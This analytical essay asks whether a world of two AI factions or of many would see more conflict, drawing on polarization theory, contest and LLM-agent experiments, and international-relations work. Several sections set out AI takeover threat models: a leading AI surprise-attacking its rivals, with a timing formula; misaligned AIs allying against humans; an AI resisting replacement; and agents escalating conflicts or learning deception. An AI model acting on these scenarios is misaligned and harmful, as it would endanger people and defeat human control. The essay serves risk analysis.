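The experiments also bear on whether large groups can get their members to contribute. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups may be more effective because each member has less opportunity to free ride. Kugler and colleagues tested this by having three people compete against five for a private prize. When the winners split the prize equally, members of the smaller group have more to gain, and the theory predicts that they will spend 7.8 tokens each against 2.8 in the larger group. This would give the smaller group about a 63 percent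 chance of winning. (Sheremeta gives the prize as 150 tokens, but these predictions are correct for a prize of 300.)

The larger group was nevertheless more likely to win. Rapoport and Bornstein had found the same in 1989 with groups of three and five whose members could contribute everything or nothing. Members of the larger group contributed less on average, but their numbers made up for it. Sheremeta reports that every experiment on group size found larger groups more likely to win, even where the theory predicted the opposite.

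This is some evidence against the extreme case in which cohesion falls so steeply with group size that large groups are no longer especially important for conflict. But we can't learn much about free riding among five million people from a group of five, where each member can see that their own tokens make a difference.

Contests also seem to be more intense when the groups are evenly matched. Brookins and colleagues sorted people with different costs of effort into two groups and found higher total spending when the groups were closer in strength. This fits the idea that two equal groups fight hardest, although the experiment varied the players' abilities rather than group sizes.

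Other experiments have let players choose their allies. Herbst and colleagues found that less competitive people were more willing to join an alliance, yet alliances that formed voluntarily spent more than those the experimenters assigned. If this holds outside the laboratory, alliances, which the contest model leaves out, could make a contest between many small groups more intense.

All the group contests whose sizes Sheremeta gives have only two sides. With two sides, binary polarization (RQ) is always twice fractionalization (F), so these experiments cannot show which index predicts spending better.

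They do show that people will give up their own money for a group they joined a few minutes earlier. The effect extends beyond tokens to physical work. In an orange grove, Erev and colleagues found that people picked 35 percent more fruit when their group was competing with another for a bonus. But neither experiment involves violence. Participants risk a small sum of money and cannot destroy anything the other side owns. The experimenter also starts the contest, and the groups usually have no chance to agree on a settlement first. We can therefore learn from the results how much effort people put into a conflict, but not why wars break out.

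These experiments also don't show that people want to hurt the other side. Sheremeta notes that experiments commonly find generosity towards one's own group and less often find hostility to outsiders.

### Rival groups of language-model agents

Researchers have also put language-model agents into groups. These agents are AI systems that read a description of a situation and choose an action by generating text. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) varied the number and size of the groups, although the agents shared points rather than fought.

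In the main experiments, eight agents were split into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made several decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other.

The group names alone produced about 2 points of favouritism. Adding a record of the ten rounds raised this by about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real record with invented ones. When an invented record showed the agents' own group favouring the other side, the agents on every model also favoured the other side. Cohesion among these agents therefore depended largely on how they had seen their group behave, whereas cohesion is fixed in the contest model.

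Chen tested the effect of group size on one model, GPT-4.1 mini. The effect of the record fell from 5.95 points with two groups of two to 3.49 with two groups of nine. In a society with one group of three and one of nine, the effect was 5.8 points for the minority and 4.3 for the majority. Both results go against Esteban and Ray's assumption that people in larger groups identify more strongly with their group.

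These results are weak evidence, however. Chen attributes the decline with size to the difficulty of telling from a longer list of names who belongs to which group, a problem that agents with better records would not have. The effect is also fragile on this model, since the usual 3.77 points vanished when Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose.

The number of groups mattered more for whether agents stayed. Chen gave some agents an invented record in which another group had excluded, blamed and robbed their group. When there were only two groups, leaving meant joining the group that had mistreated them, and almost no agent said it would. Chen then added a neutral third group and took 3 of an agent's 10 points if it moved. Every agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-6 Astra still left, as did 30 to 72 percent of those on several other models. At least 82 percent of the agents that left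 chose the neutral group.

A group facing a single rival may therefore look cohesive partly because its members have no third group to join. If so, the number of groups affects α, and two large groups could be more dangerous than the formula implies. But having other groups to join was not enough to break a group up. When Chen offered agents a free move to a richer or poorer group without any such attack, agents on eight of the fifteen models never accepted, and those on six others accepted at most 10 percent of the time.

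Results from one model may not apply to another. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies when its groups formed without a script, but showed 5.6 points of favouritism after reading an invented record of groups that favoured themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 also divided points equally but showed only 0.8 points of favouritism after reading such a record.

To study open hostility, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, divided 25 agents into two groups and placed them in a simulated town for three days. They repeatedly inserted statements into the agents' instructions and memories, for example that the agent felt physically threatened by the other group. The agents planned their own days, and some verbally attacked members of the other group.

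In some runs the groups were about equal, and in others 80 percent of the agents belonged to one group. Hostility came mainly from the majority, especially when the groups lived apart. But an 80 percent majority has four times as many potential attackers as the minority, and the difference in hostility per agent was not statistically significant. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether an equal or an unequal division leads to more conflict. It also cannot separate the effects of F and RQ, because there were only two groups. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) used 64 agents, but also had only two groups.

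Other experiments had agents compete for a limited resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents each decided in every round whether to request a unit of something like electricity or computing power, when the system could supply only one or two. Requests exceeded the supply in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models and 53.8 percent with smaller ones. Agents deciding at random, with a probability matched to the supply, would have exceeded it in 26 to 31 percent of rounds.

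Mori and Johnson describe aggressive, conservative and opportunistic "tribes", but they identified these categories of behaviour afterwards. The agents couldn't communicate and had no groups to be loyal to. The overloads probably happened because similar agents reasoned in similar ways from the same history and made their requests at the same time. Agents can therefore harm each other without forming rival groups, and making them more varied might help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports a related experiment that did include groups, but the researchers created them with an added software layer and left open whether agents would form them on their own.

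Prompted models are useful for testing how a particular AI system responds to a particular situation, because researchers can change one sentence and rerun the test. They are poor evidence about people at war. A simulated villager cannot be injured, and a model trained on human writing may repeat what it has read about group conflict. Chen's agents departed from the familiar story of group conflict by favouring the other group when their own had done so. But Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral models because popular ones such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so the amount of conflict in their simulated town depended partly on the choice of model.

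### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies both the number and the sizes of groups competing for a public prize. A new experiment could do this by randomly assigning twelve players, either people or AI agents, to two groups of six, three groups of four or six groups of two. In half of the contests, each member of the winning group would get 100 tokens, and in the other half, the winners would divide 1,200 tokens equally. The table gives the total spending that the contest model predicts, calculated with the same method as the benchmark for individuals.

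| Groups | Public prize, selfish players | Public prize, fully cohesive groups | Private prize, selfish players | Private prize, fully cohesive groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six | 50 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Three of four | 67 | 267 | 200 | 800 |
| Six of two | 83 | 167 | 500 | 1,000 |

Spending falls as the number of groups rises only when the prize is public and the groups are cohesive. Full cohesion is not necessary. With a public prize, two groups of six would spend more than six pairs if cohesion (α) were above 0.2, and more than three groups of four if it were above 1/3. The experimenter should therefore vary cohesion too, for example by letting members talk to and punish each other in only some contests.

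Unequal groups would help separate the indices. One group of six against six single players has nearly the same F as three groups of four (0.71 versus 0.67) but a much lower RQ (0.65 versus 0.89). The experimenter could also create distance between groups by paying the losers a consolation prize that depends on who wins. If the members of one group received 70 tokens whenever a particular rival group won, the distance between those two groups would be 0.3.

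To study the outbreak of conflict as well, the experimenter could first offer every group a fixed payment and hold the contest only if a group refused. The number of refusals would measure outbreak, and spending after a refusal would measure intensity.

All twelve players in a contest respond to one another, so each set of twelve counts as one independent observation. A study with 600 people would have only 50 observations. Large samples would be much easier to get with language-model agents, and Chen ran about 4,400 societies of them. But a thousand runs of one model would show only how that model behaves, so the experiment would need to include several models.

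## A few large AI factions or many small ones

If two large ethnic groups fight more than many small ones, a world with two or three AI factions (sets of AI systems that act together against rivals) should be more dangerous than a world with many differing AI systems. This inference holds only if AI factions share the features that produce this pattern in ethnic groups, such as the kind of prize they compete for and how well their members cooperate.

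### Earlier claims about one AI or several

Most writers on the subject compare one dominant AI with several. Beren (2026) notes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that until recently most commentators assumed a single system would take control of everything. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum, from one system under a global authority to a loose network of AI agents, people and institutions. Two factions and a hundred both count as "multipolar" in these discussions, so the difference between them has had little attention.

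The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, argue that several superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant system is then a gamble with a 10 percent chance of success, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. By the same arithmetic, the chance of at least one friendly faction is 19 percent with two factions and 65 percent with ten. (The chance that most of the ten are friendly is below 1 in 5,000, so humans would still depend on alliances.)

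This argument favours many factions over two, but for a reason unrelated to how often they fight. It also assumes that each system's values are drawn independently, which is doubtful if developers copy one another's methods. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for lasting war between AI systems, which could make the multipolar world the worse one.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* comes closer to contradicting the inference. It estimates that the best number of powerholders for the long-term future is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ about as much as two randomly chosen people. More value systems allow more moral trade, in which each side gives way on what it cares about less. But Forethought counts a higher likelihood of conflict as a drawback of diversity, whereas according to the inference, diversity protects against conflict.

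*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, doesn't compare two factions with many either. It recommends using a more diverse set of underlying models, but to reduce the risk of many agents failing in the same way at once rather than to prevent fighting.

Its definition of conflict is also much broader than war. When parties' goals partly differ, the definition covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. In one benchmark it describes, groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. In the other runs, the agents wasted a shared resource without attacking anyone. Evidence about civil war bears on a narrower set of risks than this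 definition covers.

### What the factions would fight over

In the contest model, two equal groups fight harder than ten only if more than about 71 percent of the prize is public, meaning that every member of the winning group enjoys that part in full. Computing power and money are mostly private, because a chip running one system's work cannot run another's at the same time. Lasting control over policy is mostly public, and it might let the winning faction decide which AI systems may operate, what developers may train them to do and whether humans can shut them down.

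The table applies the formula to a contest of each kind and to a mixture. The public shares are guesses for illustration. The factions are equal in size, fully cohesive and equally different from one another.

| Prize | Public share | Intensity, two factions | Intensity, ten factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | 10% | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Control of policy that also brings computing power | 60% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
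| Control of policy alone | 90% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Ten factions would fight about 70 percent harder than two over data centres, but two would fight about 60 percent harder than ten over policy alone. A contest over both is probably the most realistic case, because a faction that controlled policy could award itself computing power, and one that held most of the computing power might soon control policy.

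Polarization gives extra weight to large groups because a public prize benefits each of their members. Policy may not benefit each member of an AI faction in this way, but the reasoning could still apply if the faction represents human users or if each member has something of its own at stake.

But suppose a faction consists of copies of one model that all want the same state of the world, and that running more copies does not make achieving it more valuable. Control of policy is then worth as much to a small faction as to a large one. Removing the extra share from Esteban and Ray's equations turns polarization (P) into the Greenberg-Gini index (G). With equal distances between factions, the intensity is 0.50 for two factions and 0.90 for ten, however public the prize is. The 71 percent threshold does not apply to factions like these, and more factions always means more intense conflict.

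Nobody knows which description would fit future AI systems, so the inference depends on whether a goal matters more when more members share it, a question that hardly arises for people.

### Cohesion among copies

Copies of one model may escape the free-riding problem that ethnic groups face, even without loyalty to each other. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that a system should expect a near-copy of itself to make the same choice it does. If it doesn't contribute, its copies probably won't either, so it gains nothing by free riding.

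The same reasoning could restrain rival factions. A system that expects its opponent to mirror an attack has a good reason not to attack. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents, so opposing factions could easily run on the same model, and the number of models would be a poor guide to the number of factions. Similarity would then hold each faction together and also help prevent conflict between factions.

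Copies of a model can have different interests, because different users give them different tasks and information. In Chen's experiments, agents' favouritism towards their own group depended heavily on how they had seen the group behave. Many agents from one developer might still act together, even if others did not.

AI systems with different training may struggle to work together even when they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules require drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A world of many differing systems could therefore have few organized wars but many accidents.

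In a large population, high cohesion intensifies every conflict in the same proportion, so it does not by itself make two factions more dangerous than ten. The comparison changes if cohesion varies with faction size. For example, a small faction might consist entirely of copies of one model, while a large one mixes systems from several developers. If large factions are less cohesive for this reason, there is less reason to fear them most.

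### Size that can change within months

The indices are calculated from each group's share of the total, but a head count is a poor measure of an AI faction's size. The same hardware can run one large model or many small ones, and anyone with spare hardware can start more copies. A faction's share of computing power, money and other resources is a better measure. It is still imperfect, because a faction with modest resources might know of a security flaw that its larger rival has missed.

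Ethnic shares usually change over decades, but a faction's share of resources could change within months. Suppose two factions start out equal, and one doubles its resources every four months and the other every six. After a year they hold 67 and 33 percent, and after two years 80 and 20. Binary polarization (RQ) falls from 1 to 0.89 and then to 0.64.

Despite that fall, the change itself creates a reason to fight. The slower faction has an even chance of winning now but a poor one in two years. It would accept peace if its rival could guarantee it a fair share later, but the rival could break that promise once it was much stronger. Fearon described this commitment problem for states.

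*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a summary of Simon Goldstein's argument, applies the same reasoning to a conflict between AI systems and people. AI capabilities can jump unexpectedly and are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win and doubt each other's promises. Both problems could also arise between AI factions.

AI systems might have ways around these difficulties that people lack. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that could inspect each other's workings or bind themselves to an agreement in advance. Most of this work is theoretical, and a faction that let a rival inspect it might also reveal its weak points. Greater intelligence alone would not remove the problem, since the parties hide information to gain an advantage.

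### Exclusion from decisions

Ethnic groups excluded from central government rebel more often than those that share power. No AI system holds political office in its own right, so every AI faction would count as excluded under a literal measure. But practical influence varies, since systems that advise military commanders or trade large sums have access that a banned system lacks.

Ethnic groups that had recently lost power were especially likely to rebel. The nearest equivalent for AI systems might be a developer restricting or replacing a model. The comparison is loose because AI systems may not feel the resentment that Cederman and colleagues think drove those rebellions. A system could still resist replacement because being replaced would stop it from pursuing its goals.

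Two large factions can share power with a single agreement. An agreement among many small factions is more likely to exclude at least one, though large coalitions exist, as in India's government. If the excluded factions decide independently whether to fight, splitting one into several will probably produce more outbreaks of fighting, as it does in the calculation for ethnic minorities.

Advanced AI systems with different goals could ally with each other and leave humans out. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares such systems to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the same alibi without having agreed on one. The systems might similarly predict what deal the others would accept. Humans could not take part, because they cannot predict the systems' reasoning and the systems cannot predict every human's.

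This kind of bargain might be easier with fewer parties. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with only two stations, compared with 9 percent across all markets with competition. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense. Two AI factions could similarly make peace on terms that harm everyone else.

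### Outbreak and deterrence

In Esteban and Ray's 2008 model, the losses from war deter two equal sides from fighting. The model assumes that neither side can win before the other responds. An AI faction that could disable its rival in a surprise attack would have much less to fear from starting a war.

*The Polarity Problem* includes a simple model of such an attack. The leading system succeeds if it can prepare its attack before the next system has appeared and built a defence:

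attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second system appears about 60 days after the first and needs 3 days to defend itself. If an attack takes around 6 days to prepare, the first system almost certainly succeeds. If the lag is only 15 days and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the first system has about a 0.3 percent chance of success.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that the lag shrinks as more groups try to build such systems. If so, a leader with many rivals has less time to eliminate them all. They also think that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict when both sides invest little, because a defender has to find the particular flaw the attacker will use. As investment grows, defenders may find most of the flaws and gain the advantage. Two rich factions might therefore be harder to surprise than ten poor ones.

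Inequality between factions could matter more than their number. In the 2008 model, the danger comes from one large group facing several small ones. A leading AI developer with several much weaker competitors would fit that description, while two or ten equal factions would not. A fairer division of the gains could, however, remove the leader's reason to attack.

### Total harm and harm to bystanders

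Fewer conflicts do not necessarily mean less total harm. With full cohesion and a fully public prize, a war between two equal factions has an intensity of 0.25, and a war among ten has an intensity of 0.09. If the wars last equally long, the ten factions would have to fight about 2.8 times as often to waste as much. With a private prize, the intensities are 0.50 and 0.90, so the ten would waste as much by fighting about 56% as often.

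These figures cover only what the factions lose by fighting. Humans might be a party to the conflict, with some power to fight back and make deals. They might instead be the prize, and if the winner could use them as workers, customers or voters, both sides would have some reason not to harm them. Or they might be bystanders, who could lose electricity, food supplies or their lives without either faction taking those losses into account.

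Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict can harm humans without harming the AI systems involved. Deterrence would not protect people in that case. Two factions that wanted to preserve their data centres might avoid attacking each other's and fight over power stations and communication networks instead.

The size of the largest war may also matter more to bystanders than the number of wars. A society can recover from many local failures if the rest of the country still works, but it may not recover from one conflict that interrupts food and electricity everywhere. This is an argument against having two factions that each control half the economy, even if they are very unlikely to fight.

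The case for many small factions assumes that a faction's power to do harm depends on its size. But a faction with 1 percent of the world's computing power might still be able to release a dangerous virus or shut down a power grid. If many small factions had such abilities, the chance that at least one would use them would rise with the number of factions. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 18 percent with twenty factions and 2 percent with two. The contest model leaves this risk out because it counts only the effort groups put into the contest as damage.

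### When small factions form blocs

Many small factions might form coalitions. If ten equal factions split into coalitions of six and four, binary polarization (RQ) rises from 0.36 to 0.96. If each coalition acts as a single faction, a war over policy would be almost as intense as one between two equal factions.

In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), the political scientist Fotini Christia studied how armed groups choose their allies, using two years of field research in Afghanistan and Bosnia and an analysis of 53 civil wars with more than two parties. She found that alliances formed, changed and broke up mainly because of the distribution of power between and within groups. Shared identity mattered much less, and groups that called each other bitter enemies could be allies the next day.

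She argues that each group looks for a minimum winning coalition. According to an ISSF roundtable on the book, this is an alliance that is strong enough to win but has as few partners as possible. If there are ten equal factions and winning requires more than half the total strength, six would ally against the other four. A seventh partner would make victory safer but leave less for the other six.

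Steinwand and Metternich (2020), in *Who Joins and Who Fights?*, model the same choice as a trade-off between pooling resources and having to divide the gains. The trade-off is sharpest for a private prize such as computing power. If the prize is public, such as control over policy, factions that want the same policy can all enjoy it, so they lose less by adding partners. The public prizes that make two large sides fight hardest may therefore also encourage small factions to form two large sides.

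Christia's findings weaken the idea that differences between AI systems would keep them from allying. Systems with quite different goals might unite against the strongest faction while it threatened them all. In MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, Christia advises policymakers not to rely on race, language or religion to predict who will be allies. Predicting alliances between AI systems from their developers or goals could be just as misleading.

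But blocs of this kind often don't last. Christia describes alliances in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq that formed and broke up rapidly, and finds that even homogeneous groups could split. Two AI blocs might therefore be less cohesive than two factions that were each unified from the start. They might also produce more outbreaks of conflict, because every change of sides alters the balance of power.

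Her evidence comes from wars already under way, when groups had urgent reasons to find allies, so it doesn't show that many small AI factions would divide into two blocs in peacetime. Developers could also try to prevent rivalry by combining their projects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests agreements between developers, possibly to build a joint system. A merger would remove one conflict but create a larger faction. If every project joined, the world would have the single dominant AI that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider less safe.

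### Two great powers or many

AI factions that no government can control may resemble states more than ethnic groups. Ethnic groups usually live under a government, even if a weak one, whereas states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether peace is more likely with two great powers or several.

Kenneth Waltz argues in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. He assumes that states seek power as a means to security. Two great powers know who their main rival is and depend mostly on their own strength. When there are several, it is less clear who threatens whom and who will respond. A weak ally can also drag a strong one into war, as Austria-Hungary did to Germany in 1914.

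Waltz accepted that two great powers can overreact to each other, but he considered this less dangerous than the miscalculations common among several powers. His case draws heavily on the Cold War, a single period whose peace may have depended more on both sides having nuclear weapons than on there being only two great powers.

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argue that a system with many powers is more stable than one with few. If there are only two powers, each can devote all its attention to the other, but if there are ten, each can give any one rival only a ninth of its attention on average. When one country adds weapons, each of the others is also less alarmed, because the weapons may be meant for somebody else. And with more powers, more relationships are possible, so two countries that disagree about one matter may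 need each other for another. *International Subsystems* (1970) describes these cross-cutting alliances as central to Deutsch and Singer's argument.

But Deutsch and Singer did not think a system of many powers would last. In their model, such a system eventually destroys itself, though a system of two tight blocs is much less stable in both the short and long run. They hoped that a world with more powers would give people time to find a more dependable basis for peace.

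The two sides are partly describing different situations. Waltz describes two powers so strong that their allies hardly matter, while Deutsch and Singer warn about two tightly organized blocs. Two AI factions with one developer each would be closer to Waltz's case. If ten factions formed two blocs, each faction would still depend on unreliable partners, which Waltz considered a danger of a world with many powers. The factions would also have lost the cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer expected to keep the peace.

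Håvard Hegre's *Polarization and Interstate Conflict* (2008) applied Esteban and Ray's measure to states. Hegre tested whether militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war, were more common when the world or a region was polarized by income or political system. A longer draft from 2005 also covered votes in the United Nations. The results were inconclusive. In the draft, income polarization had no significant relationship with conflict worldwide between 1900 and 2000 (z = −1.34). It was associated with more conflict in the Americas and less in Europe, and had no significant relationship with it in Asia or the Middle East.

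Esteban and Schneider, introducing the journal issue that contains Hegre's article, wrote that recent research strongly indicates that polarization makes violent conflict more likely both within and between states. Hegre's results do not support the claim about conflict between states.

Hegre's results are not strong evidence against the inference either. He notes that most countries can fight only their neighbours, but his indices leave out geographic distance. That omission would matter less for AI factions that fight through computer networks. He also adjusted the measure to remove the effect of the number of countries, because the original index for Europe fell by about a quarter when the Soviet Union broke up. The adjustment makes sense for comparing a century of changing borders, but the inference depends on the number of countries, so his study cannot show whether a few large states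 are more dangerous than many small ones.

Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008) argues that larger and more powerful countries have more ability and more incentive to enter military disputes. If the same is true of AI factions, each large faction would be more dangerous than each small one, but there would be fewer large ones.

Hegre also distinguishes ethnic groups, which differ in ways that existed before a conflict, such as language and religion, from states, which can become enemies by changing their alliances. This matters for choosing which of the two to compare with AI factions, because AI factions could divide in either way. Maoz (2006), in *Network Polarization, Network Interdependence, and International Conflict, 1816-2002*, adds that polarization between states depends on which relationship one measures. AI systems might similarly divide one way by goals and another way by the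 companies that supply their computing power.

### The case for each answer

Two or three large factions look most dangerous when they are competing for permanent control of policy. Ordinary political losers can try again at the next election, but a faction that expected to be shut down or permanently excluded would have little reason to save resources for later. In Indonesia, polarization made elections for a single powerful mayor more violent, but not parliamentary elections. If two sides were evenly matched, each could reasonably expect to win, and they might fight for a long time. Few neutral powers would be left to mediate or to help people recover.

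Many small factions look more dangerous than a few large ones when they compete for computing power and when an attack that takes few resources can do great damage. Ten factions form 45 pairs, and an agreement can break down in any of them. Competition may also favour aggressive systems. Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting AI systems for outperforming their rivals can encourage deception and spite. They also describe a simulation in which AI agents controlled eight countries. All five language models tested escalated conflicts in some form, even from a neutral start. Having eight countries did not prevent escalation, but the simulation had no two-country version for comparison.

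There is also a good case for rejecting the analogy altogether. Unlike an ethnic group, an AI faction can copy its members, retrain them or merge with a rival, and the same model can work for both sides. It is therefore unclear what a faction's share or its distance from another faction would mean from one month to the next. AI factions have fought no wars on which to test the indices, and even for ethnic conflict, polarization does little to help forecast where a war will start. Developers and governments would probably learn more by finding out what particular AI systems compete for, whether a surprise attack could succeed and whether rival systems can make lasting agreements.
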